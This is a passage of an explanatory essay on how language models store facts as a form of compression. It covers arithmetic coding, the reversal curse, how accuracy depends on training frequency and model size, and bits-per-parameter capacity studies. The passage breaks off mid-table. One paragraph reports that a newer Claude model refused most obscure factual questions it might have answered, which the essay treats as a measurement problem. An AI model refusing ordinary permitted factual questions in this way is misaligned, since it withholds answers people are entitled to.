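# Rare facts, reversed questions, and what language models compress

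## What does it mean to say that a language model compresses facts?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that developers set by training. Most current models have billions of them. In training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody enters facts directly, but the trained model can answer questions about capitals, films and treaties without being given a document, so the weights must hold factual information in some form.

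Two failures give clues about that form. Models answer questions about frequently mentioned facts far better than questions about rare ones. Also, a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Recent models still show a partial gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5's recall rate was 82.9% on questions in the direct order and 74% on reversed ones.

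People often describe a language model as a compressed copy of its training text. That description is partly exact mathematics and partly analogy, and failures on rare facts and reversed questions look different depending on which part you mean.

### Prediction loss as a code length

Suppose a text reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and a model gives the token "Mary" a probability of 1/8 after "is". Encoding a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so "Mary" takes 3 bits, the number needed to pick out one of eight equally likely options. It would take 1 bit at probability 1/2 and 10 bits at 1/1024. The total number of bits for all the tokens is the text's code length under that model. The average per token is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces.

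Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses a model's probabilities to encode text as an actual string of almost exactly this many bits. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that occurs, then divides that share in the same way for the next symbol. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI". Its toy model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45; "I" then has probability 0.6 and takes the piece from 0.09 to 0.36. At the end, the encoder sends a binary number that identifies the last interval, here seven digits long. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text. Likely symbols narrow the interval less than unlikely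 ones, and a wider interval takes fewer digits to specify.

A lower loss on a text therefore means a shorter code for it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) starts from this equivalence. Delétang and colleagues conclude that ordinary language-model training already has maximum compression as its objective. They also compared compressors on the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia dump. The common program gzip shrank the file to 32.3% of its original size, the stronger LZMA2 to 23.0%, and Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to 8.3%.

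That figure leaves out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the original file is one gigabyte. With the weights included, the "compressed" file is 14,008.3% of the original size. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind saves more space than it takes up only when it compresses terabytes of text or more.

A short code also doesn't prove that the weights hold the facts in the text. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, yet it coded image patches and recorded speech into fewer bytes than PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model's predictions adapt to patterns earlier in the same input. If a page has already named Cruise's mother twice, a model can encode the third mention in few bits, even if its weights contain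 nothing about her.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that knowledge in the weights and information in the context can substitute for each other. They trained models of up to 750 million parameters on the same amount of text cut into windows of different lengths. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, asked without supporting documents, peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. The models are small, and the tests depend on common sense as much as on named facts, but the result is a reason to distinguish the two sources. For stored facts, the relevant measure is how well a model predicts an answer that its input has not supplied.

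### The text is recoverable, the weights are not a copy

Arithmetic coding with a language model is lossless, so the receiver gets back every character. Bad predictions make the code longer but don't cause errors. However, recovering the text exactly requires both the model's weights and the encoded bits, and someone who asks a chatbot a question has only the weights.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, make this division explicit by treating training as the construction of a two-part code. Write *K*(*X*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs the training text *X*, *K*(*M*) for the length of a description of the model, and *L*_M(*X*) for the code length of the text under that model. Then

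*K*(*X*) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *L*_M(*X*) + a constant.

Regularities that the weights capture shorten *L*_M(*X*), and anything they miss adds to it, whether a chance choice of wording or a fact the model had no room for. The weights and the code of length *L*_M(*X*) are lossless together. The weights alone are a smaller, lossy description from which one can recover only part of *X*.

How selective is that record? Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, examine training as lossy compression and expressly distinguish this from using a finished model to code text losslessly. Lossy formats keep what serves a purpose. An MP3 file drops frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and a JPEG drops shades of colour that they hardly see. For a language model in training, the purpose is predicting the text that follows. Conklin and colleagues write the trade-off as a quantity to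 minimise,

*I*(*X*;*Z*) − β *I*(*Y*;*Z*),

where *X* is now the preceding text, *Y* the text that follows, *Z* the model's internal state, and *I* mutual information, the number of bits that learning one thing saves in describing another. The first term is a charge for everything retained about the input. The second is a credit for whatever helps with the continuation, and β sets how much the credit counts.

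In OLMo2 7B, an open model, they found that during training the internal states first gained information about the following text and later lost information about the input. The states moved towards the limit at which all the information they retain about the input is useful for predicting the following text. These estimates come from internal states on 10,000 samples of web text, mostly with single tokens as the unit. The estimates show that training discards a great deal of information, but do not identify which facts the model retains.

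We also have to measure loss differently for text than for pictures. A photograph is a definite original, and any deviation from it counts as damage, whereas a rewritten paragraph can change every word and keep its content, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. Changing a single name, however, can lose a fact. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the woman who gave birth to Tom Cruise" preserves the fact, but the original sentence with another woman's name in it does not.

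### The blurry JPEG

The view of language models as lossy compression reached a wide public through *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), a New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. The essay opens with workers at a German construction company photocopying a floor plan in 2013. The plan's three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three labels read 14.13 in sharp print. To save space, the photocopier's software stored one image for patches that looked alike, and it had merged the labels.

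Chiang asks the reader to imagine compressing the whole Web to a hundredth of its size and then asking the compressed copy questions. It would keep the gist but lose exact quotations. ChatGPT, he writes, is like a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", except that the blur goes unnoticed because it comes out as fluent sentences. On this view, ChatGPT's invented answers are compression artifacts, like the room labels.

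Chiang also discusses the idea that good compression requires understanding. For example, the best way to shrink a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He doubted that language models had done anything comparable, because GPT-3, a model from 2020, got most two-digit sums right but only about ten per cent of five-digit ones. That evidence doesn't apply to current systems, but his broader suspicion that rephrasing can pass for understanding doesn't depend on it.

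*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply posted within a week on the blog Computational Complexity, compares training to making orange-juice concentrate. Training treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written and takes out the randomness, and generating text adds some back. On this account, training loses accidental details and keeps the substance. The comparison works well for grammar or supply and demand. It helps less with a name like Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which no general rule would yield and which closely resembles the accidental details that training removes.

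The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) gives a different reply in *Representation in large language models*, accepting that models are compressors but denying that this counts against their having representations, because compression may be how the representations form. Yetman defines a representation as an internal state that carries information about something in a form the system can exploit. Using that information must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. A look-up table is different because it has answers only for the inputs it lists, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

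Part of Yetman's evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. With a quarter of the game tree missing from its training data, it still produced legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. A stored list of sequences could not do that. But the result leaves open how a model stores arbitrary facts, such as the names of film actors' mothers, which can't be worked out from rules the way legal Othello moves can.

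### Two readings of a stored fact

Here, a fact is a statement that links two entities by a relation, such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A forward question gives the entity that came first in the training text and asks for the second ("Who is Tom Cruise's mother?"). A reverse question gives the second and asks for the first ("Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"). If the training text had read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise", the labels would be swapped. Comparing the two kinds of question is fair only when each has a definite answer. "Who was born in London?" has many correct answers, which makes it hard regardless of how the model stores facts.

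The relational reading is that the weights hold a lossy record of which things stand in which relations, usable from either end. The directional reading is that they hold one-way links from a cue to what followed it in the training text. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish the two readings. "Tom Cruise" reduces uncertainty about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" by exactly as many bits as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" does about "Tom Cruise". Partly for this reason, Yetman adds the condition that a system be able to exploit the information. For example, a printed telephone directory contains the information needed to identify whose number is 555-0142, but its alphabetical order doesn't help a reader find the name.

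The closest published counterpart to the two readings is in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts two kinds of memory built on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in a model. In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary and a separate matrix *W* stores the links. Suppose the vectors for Cruise and Pfeiffer, *a* and *b*, have length 1 and are at right angles, and the link is stored as *W* = *ab*ᵀ. The score for Pfeiffer given Cruise is then *a*ᵀ*Wb* = 1, but the score for Cruise given Pfeiffer is *b*ᵀ*Wa* = 0. A geometric memory, at its simplest, has no separate matrix, and training moves the embeddings themselves so that related entities have a large dot product. Since *a*·*b* = *b*·*a*, the link is equally strong in both directions.

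The match is loose, however. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mainly study whether a memory captures distant connections in a network of facts. In their large experiments, they had to train on every link in both directions to get around the reversal curse. They leave the exact relation between the reversal curse and geometric memory to future work.

Structured embeddings do not guarantee that a model can recall a fact in both directions either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each subject's embedding contains codes for all its attributes, with one block for "mother", another for "birthplace" and so on. A small network selects the block needed to answer the question. Because this design stores each fact under its subject, getting from the mother to the son would require another entry under the mother.

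The two readings lead to different expectations in two of three cases.

| Case | Relational reading | Directional reading |
|---|---|---|
| A rare fact | Poor answers from both ends, because the record is too faint | Poor answers to the forward question, because the link is too weak |
| A reverse question about a well-known fact | About as good as the forward question | Failure, unless some training text ran in that order |
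| Storage when training teaches both directions | Little more than for one direction | About double, one link each way |

As the first row shows, frequency effects alone cannot decide the matter. Rare facts would be lost from a blurred picture of the world, in which fine detail goes first, but also from a limited store of one-way links. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) analyses a memory of the second kind, with finite capacity and links from each cue to a single response. The cues follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are very rare, and some links form faster than others. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) gives a similar analysis of next-token links under the same kind of distribution, and *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit on how many associations a simple memory can hold. Pan and colleagues' theory,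 on which a model acquires knowledge in order of frequency, fits either reading because it does not depend on whether a stored fact can be recalled from either end.

Frequency is more informative if we count the two orders separately. On the relational reading, a thousand sentences that mention Cruise before Pfeiffer should help a model name Pfeiffer's son nearly as much as they help it name Cruise's mother. On the directional reading, they should hardly help it name Pfeiffer's son, and the relevant count is the number of sentences that mention Pfeiffer first.

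## How strongly does accuracy depend on how often a fact appeared in training?

The best-known measurements of how accuracy depends on training frequency ignore word order. They count a document whether it names Cruise or Pfeiffer first, so they cannot show whether the relational or the directional reading is correct. They do show the size of the effect that both readings have to explain.

### Counting the documents behind a question

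Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers with the contents of their training text. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear only a few times. For a trivia question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A plain text search would miss documents that call the poet Alighieri, so they used entity linking, in which software matches each mention of a person, place or thing to a database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

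A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. So a count of 30 matching documents includes, on average, about 10 that would answer the question. No question has a count of zero, because the pipeline discarded questions with no matching document as probable linking errors.

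The largest open model tested, BLOOM-176B from 2022, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents in the training data and over 55% when there were 10,000. That is an average gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version, which must therefore have answered less than a quarter of them correctly.

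Questions about rare facts are harder for a model only when it has to answer from its weights. To test whether the questions themselves were harder, Kandpal and colleagues gave human annotators the relevant Wikipedia text, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Models that were given the right paragraph along with the question showed the same trend.

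How often the question's entity and the answer's entity appear separately doesn't explain the pattern either. Overall, accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention only one of them. But among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted which ones a model got right. For example, thousands of pages about Tom Cruise do little to help a model name his mother if they never mention her.

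### Deleting the documents

This is still a correlation, and common facts might be easier to learn for some other reason. To test that, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages, and a second model on a reduced version. To make the reduced version, they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little, since the first had already answered most of them wrong.

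The result is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers. However, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, which doesn't correct for this difference, though a slight general decline is unlikely to cause a large drop on common facts. They also deleted either all or none of a question's documents, so we still have only correlational data on how much each additional document, between ten and ten thousand, improves accuracy.

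One reason to expect accuracy to depend on frequency is that training adjusts the model's weights each time a fact appears. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note that the expected adjustment is proportional to the fact's share of the training text. A rare fact gets few and irregular adjustments, which later training on more common material can overwrite. This could happen even if the model hasn't run out of space, though limited space could make it worse.

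More text of the same kind would not obviously help, because a fact that is rare in one collection tends to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by document count in five collections, including Wikipedia and several scrapes of the web, and found pairwise correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the rankings. They also extrapolated from BLOOM's results on questions with fewer than 100 documents and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. Their introduction gives a figure of around 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy. Both figures are at least thousands of times larger than the largest model they tested, so neither is worth much as a forecast.

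### Popularity as a stand-in

Counting documents requires access to the training text, which most developers of leading models don't release. Mallen and colleagues, who introduced the PopQA questions in 2022, instead measured the popularity of entities by Wikipedia page views and also found a strong correlation with accuracy. *Head-to-Tail*, a 2023 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, likewise groups its questions by popularity. Page views are only a proxy for training frequency, because a widely read page can contain facts that hardly any documents state.

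Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, manually checked 700 sentences from models' answers to factual questions. Sentences were correct 24% of the time when their subject and object never appeared together in a reference collection of text, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times. Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with memory, because false sentences often link unrelated things, which documents seldom mention together. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from questions with known answers.

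Fan and colleagues also report scores for small open models without access to documents. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 74.7% of TriviaQA questions, 32.0% of PopQA and 5.7% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. TriviaQA questions are often about facts for which Kandpal and colleagues counted between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. The three sets differ in more than frequency, but the range of scores shows that any one of them is a poor measure of a model's general factual knowledge.

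### Obscure facts and model size in 2026

BLOOM is long out of date, and outsiders can't repeat the document count for current proprietary models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead tests 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 1,400 questions graded by obscurity. Many ask when a given university, museum or bridge was founded or opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li tried to exclude anything a model could work out from rules, so that it could answer correctly only if it had stored the fact.

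The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Six landmark models of increasing capability, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the boundaries. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third landmark answers it and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

Averaged over the tiers, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size:

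accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀ *N* + a constant,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The fit covers 93 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and it has an *R*² of 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variance in their scores.

The straight line averages over tiers that behave quite differently. In the first tier, a tenfold increase in model size added only about 7 points, because even small models do well there. It added almost 30 points in the fourth tier and about 2 in the seventh, where nearly every model fails. The best proprietary models do better on rare facts but still miss most of the rarest. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of questions correctly overall and 67.4% in the sixth tier, but the strongest models got only 22% to 28% in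 the seventh, and some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses.

Li also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the measured gain on these questions at fixed size was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The gain would be 1.29 points a month under the Densing Law, a published estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Newer models are clearly better at many skills, and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size.

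There is no detectable gain over time, and the data rule out anything close to the Densing rate. A smaller improvement is still possible, because the top of the interval is about 4 points a year. By Li's slope, a model about 80% larger would gain the same amount.

### How far to trust the fit

Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, wrote the paper alone, and its first version had serious errors. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside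 review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised version counts a wrong answer the same as no answer and removes 89 ambiguous questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This is a poor estimate of size, since it could be off by about threefold either way. In terms of score, the same spread means that models of equal size typically fall within about 8 points of the line, a fairly tight relation given how much their training differs.

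The finding of no gain over time is better supported. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it on the original data with controls for vendor and model family, with and without the scoring error, and it held each time. They were less convinced by a result about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. In Li's data, the total number of parameters predicts these models' accuracy better than the number in use (*R*² of 0.67 against 0.41), which would make sense if facts are spread over all the experts. But the numbers in use cover a narrow range, which lowers their *R*², and the two measures performed much closer to each other when predicting the size of a model left out of the fit.

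The filter on the questions is a bigger problem for the trend itself. Li dropped about 15% of questions because a stronger landmark model missed them while a weaker one got them right. Some were no doubt ambiguous, but a small model may also know something a large one doesn't because its developers chose different training text. Dropping those questions removes evidence that something other than size matters. The filter uses only six models, so it can't have produced the whole trend across 93 models, but it probably makes the fit look somewhat closer than it is.

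The tiers also measure frequency only indirectly. Li aimed for a range of popularity when collecting questions, but each question's final tier depends on which landmarks answered it correctly. Low accuracy in the seventh tier is therefore partly a result of how the tier is defined, and the fit is better evidence about size than about exposures (appearances of a fact in training, in any wording).

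Li comes closer to measuring frequency by comparing the share of models that answer a question with outside measures of prominence. For 78 questions about institutions and places, that share had a correlation of 0.77 with English Wikipedia page views. The correlation with the number of Wikipedia language editions covering an entity was weaker, at 0.50 on a larger set. For computer scientists, citation counts and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variance.

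The same data show that an entity's fame doesn't carry all its facts along equally. Li compared questions that ask for the name of an entity with questions that ask for the year of its founding:

| Wikipedia language editions covering the entity | Average share of models giving the name | Average share of models giving the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

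A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents. Nearly all of them name it, but few say when it opened. Li concludes that each fact needs enough mentions of its own. The table alone doesn't prove this, because names and years are different kinds of answer and the most prominent group contains only 39 questions. But it is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that how often a single entity appears doesn't predict accuracy when the pair rarely appears together.

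### Current scores without search tools

Closed-book benchmarks, which forbid search tools, give a more current picture of how much models can recall. SimpleQA Verified is a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA with wrong labels and duplicates removed. According to LLM Stats' *SimpleQA Verified* page, Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the benchmark's release with an F1 score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 (both are 2025 models). F1 combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts.

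The latest results come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to score knowledge and guessing separately. An AI agent wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model lowers it by declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. A net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives refusals zero.

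Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% would then imply that it answered roughly 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable recalled more, but Carbon was much more likely to decline a question it would have got wrong.

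Earlier in 2026, the best accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The 68% figure comes from a different question set, but the rise is unlikely to come from an easier test, because the new set leaves out questions that had become too easy and lowers most models' scores. The rise also does not conflict with Li's flat trend, which holds size fixed. When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's reported 3 trillion parameters might be the reason.

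These scores show that recall without search is still far from complete, but not how much of the shortfall is due to rarity, because neither benchmark measures how often each answer appeared in training.

### Wording, names and refusals

A common fact usually appears in many wordings as well as many copies. One document says that Dante was born in Florence, another calls him a native of the city, and a third begins with Florence and lists the poets born there. A rare fact may appear in only one sentence, which other sites repeat. Kandpal and colleagues counted ten copies the same as ten rephrasings, and neither they nor Li varied the two separately. If the directional reading is right, the difference could matter a great deal, because new wordings supply new cues and some put the second entity first. The curve from 10 to 10,000 documents may therefore reflect variety of wording as much as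 repetition.

Names can make researchers harder for models to recognise and their citations harder to count correctly. In Li's data, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names or a single initial as their given name, against 44.6% of those with distinctive names, after controlling for citations. When several people share a name, the training text links it to several careers, and a question that gives only the name may have no single right answer. The citation records also mixed up people with the same name. In a closer audit of 20 researchers, three of the four who seemed highly cited but were rarely recognised by models had been credited with someone else's citations. Badhe and colleagues add that tokenisers tend to break rare names into many pieces, which may make them harder to learn even with the same number of exposures.

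Refusals can make models seem to know fewer rare facts than they do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of Li's questions correctly, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 answered 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li's method also estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of the size of Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to caution rather than to a smaller model. Models refuse mostly on obscure questions, so a test that counts refusals as failures will overstate how steeply knowledge declines as facts get rarer. The refusals don't show whether Sonnet 4 still knows the answers, because a model can refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer.

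Guessing has the opposite effect, because some guesses will be right by luck, especially where only a few answers are plausible. Google's smaller Gemma models almost never refuse, and on the hardest three tiers 89% to 97% of their failures were wrong answers. Badhe and colleagues also suggest that ordinary text generation hides rare facts, because it often discards improbable words before choosing the next one. That can't explain Kandpal and colleagues' results or most of Li's. In those tests, the models picked the most probable token at every step, so if a rare name was missing from an answer, the model had ranked something else above it.

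## Would a compressor with limited space lose the rare facts?

When a model ranks another name above Mary Lee Pfeiffer's, its weights may have had no room for hers. To assess that explanation, consider a compressor that has a fixed number of bits for facts and uses them as well as possible. Would it lose the rare facts first, and would its losses resemble those of real models?

### Dividing a fixed number of bits

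Pan and colleagues treat this as a minimisation problem. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the training text that states fact *i*, *m*ᵢ the number of bits the model spends on it, and *D*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ) the remaining error, measured as extra code length each time the fact appears. With a budget of *C* bits, the best compressor minimises

Σ *p*ᵢ *D*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ), subject to Σ *m*ᵢ ≤ *C*.

The shares act as weights because training adds up the loss over the whole text, so a poorly stored fact adds more to the total loss if the text states it often. Pan and colleagues also assume that the error on a fact falls exponentially with the number of bits used to store it.

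For example, suppose four facts appear in the ratio 8:4:2:1, and each bit halves the error on the fact that receives it. The first bit helps most on the most common fact, where it cuts the frequency-weighted error from 8 to 4. A second bit on that fact or a first bit on the next most common one would each reduce the error by 2, while any other bit would reduce it by at most 1. The best way to use three bits is therefore to give two to the most common fact, one to the next, and none to the two rarest.

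| Budget in bits | Best split | Weighted errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 |

With 6 bits, the errors are equal when weighted by how often each fact appears in training. On a benchmark with one question per fact, every fact has the same weight. The errors per question are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the model still knows nothing about the rarest fact.

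The best compressor keeps adding bits to a fact until the next bit would save more elsewhere. If a fact is so rare that even its first bit would save more elsewhere, the fact gets no bits, so the best compressor has a frequency cutoff.

With very many facts, the outcome depends on how steeply frequency declines. Pan and colleagues assume that the *k*th most common fact has a share proportional to *k*^(−*s*), a form of Zipf's law. If each bit halves the error, the budget comes to about 1.44*s* bits per fact above the cutoff, so doubling it doubles the number of facts that get any space. They prove that the total avoidable error shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−(*s*−1)). Fact *k* contributes in proportion to the smaller of *k*^(−*s*) and *C*^(−*s*), so all facts well above the cutoff contribute about equally, while those below it keep their original error.

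Pan and colleagues estimate that *s* is between 1.35 and 1.5, based on the losses of models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. If *s* is 1.5, avoidable error is proportional to 1/√*C*, so halving the error takes four times the space.

The exponential assumption makes the losses gradual, but rare facts would be lost without it too. If every bit used to store a fact saved the same amount until the record was complete, the best compressor would complete the facts one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and would still have no space left for the rarest.

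To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. As model size increased, the loss fell first on the most frequent of four classes of facts and last on the rarest, closely matching the predicted curves. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data. Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff in models trained on FineWeb-Edu and tested on PopQA, though they used the answer's popularity as a proxy for frequency in that test.

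However, common facts also improved before rare ones within a single training run, so a large model early in training can look like a fully trained small model.

Even a learner with unlimited space has to see a fact before it can store it. For that case, Pan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the avoidable loss per sentence after *N* sentences of training. The part due to grammar shrinks as 1/*N* and the part due to facts as 1/*N*^(1−1/*s*), ignoring logarithmic factors. At *s* = 1.5, halving the bound on the factual part takes eight times as much text. Rare facts are learned last whether the model is short of space or short of training, so we need experiments that vary space and training separately.

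### Too little space or too little training?

To measure how much a model can hold, researchers need facts of known size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They used sentence templates to turn these attributes into biographies, one of which begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. All five attributes take about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

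Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on such biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model had to hold to predict as well as it did. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes held about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they held about 1 bit per parameter. The models had the same amount of space in both cases, so the difference came from training.

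The limit of 2 bits was fairly robust. Storing each weight in 8 bits didn't reduce it, though storing each in 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts held only 1.3 times less information than ordinary models of the same total size, though they used just 8.8% of their parameters per token. This supports the idea, suggested by the results of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that total size matters more for storing facts than the number of parameters used per token.

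Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured capacity on uniformly random data. Random data contain no patterns, so anything a model stores about them must be memorised.

The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could supply when given a person's name, while Morris and colleagues counted any information about the particular dataset. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised until they were full, then memorised less of the particular dataset as they began to generalise. We would expect this if general patterns and particulars share the same space. The decline doesn't show that facts about the world were lost, because their method separates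 information about one dataset from information about the process that produced it, and a true fact can belong to either.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Llama-3.1-8B is slightly larger, yet it answered only 32.0% of PopQA questions correctly in Fan and colleagues' tests. The answers to PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions would take up a tiny part of that capacity. If the model missed questions for lack of space, something other than facts must be taking up that space.

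Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding junk, meaning text with little worth storing, to the training data. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures to each fact, they stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk on 100 exposures.

Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold without adding parameters or exposures. What a model stores therefore depends on whether training can separate the useful text from the rest, as well as on the model's size and the number of exposures.

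Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a more realistic mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. The mixing ratio is the proportion of training tokens that come from the biographies. The researchers tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it continued with exactly the right city.

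At a fixed mixing ratio, small models scored close to zero, but accuracy rose quickly to over 60% once models passed a certain size. At a fixed model size, there was a similar threshold in the mixing ratio. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the mix, but scored 80% when they made up 40%.

More training helped little below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still scored close to zero at a ratio of 20%, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. As Gu and colleagues lowered the ratio, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at first in proportion to the inverse of the ratio, then at least exponentially.

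| Experiment | Exposures to each fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, biographies only | 1,000 | 2 bits per parameter |
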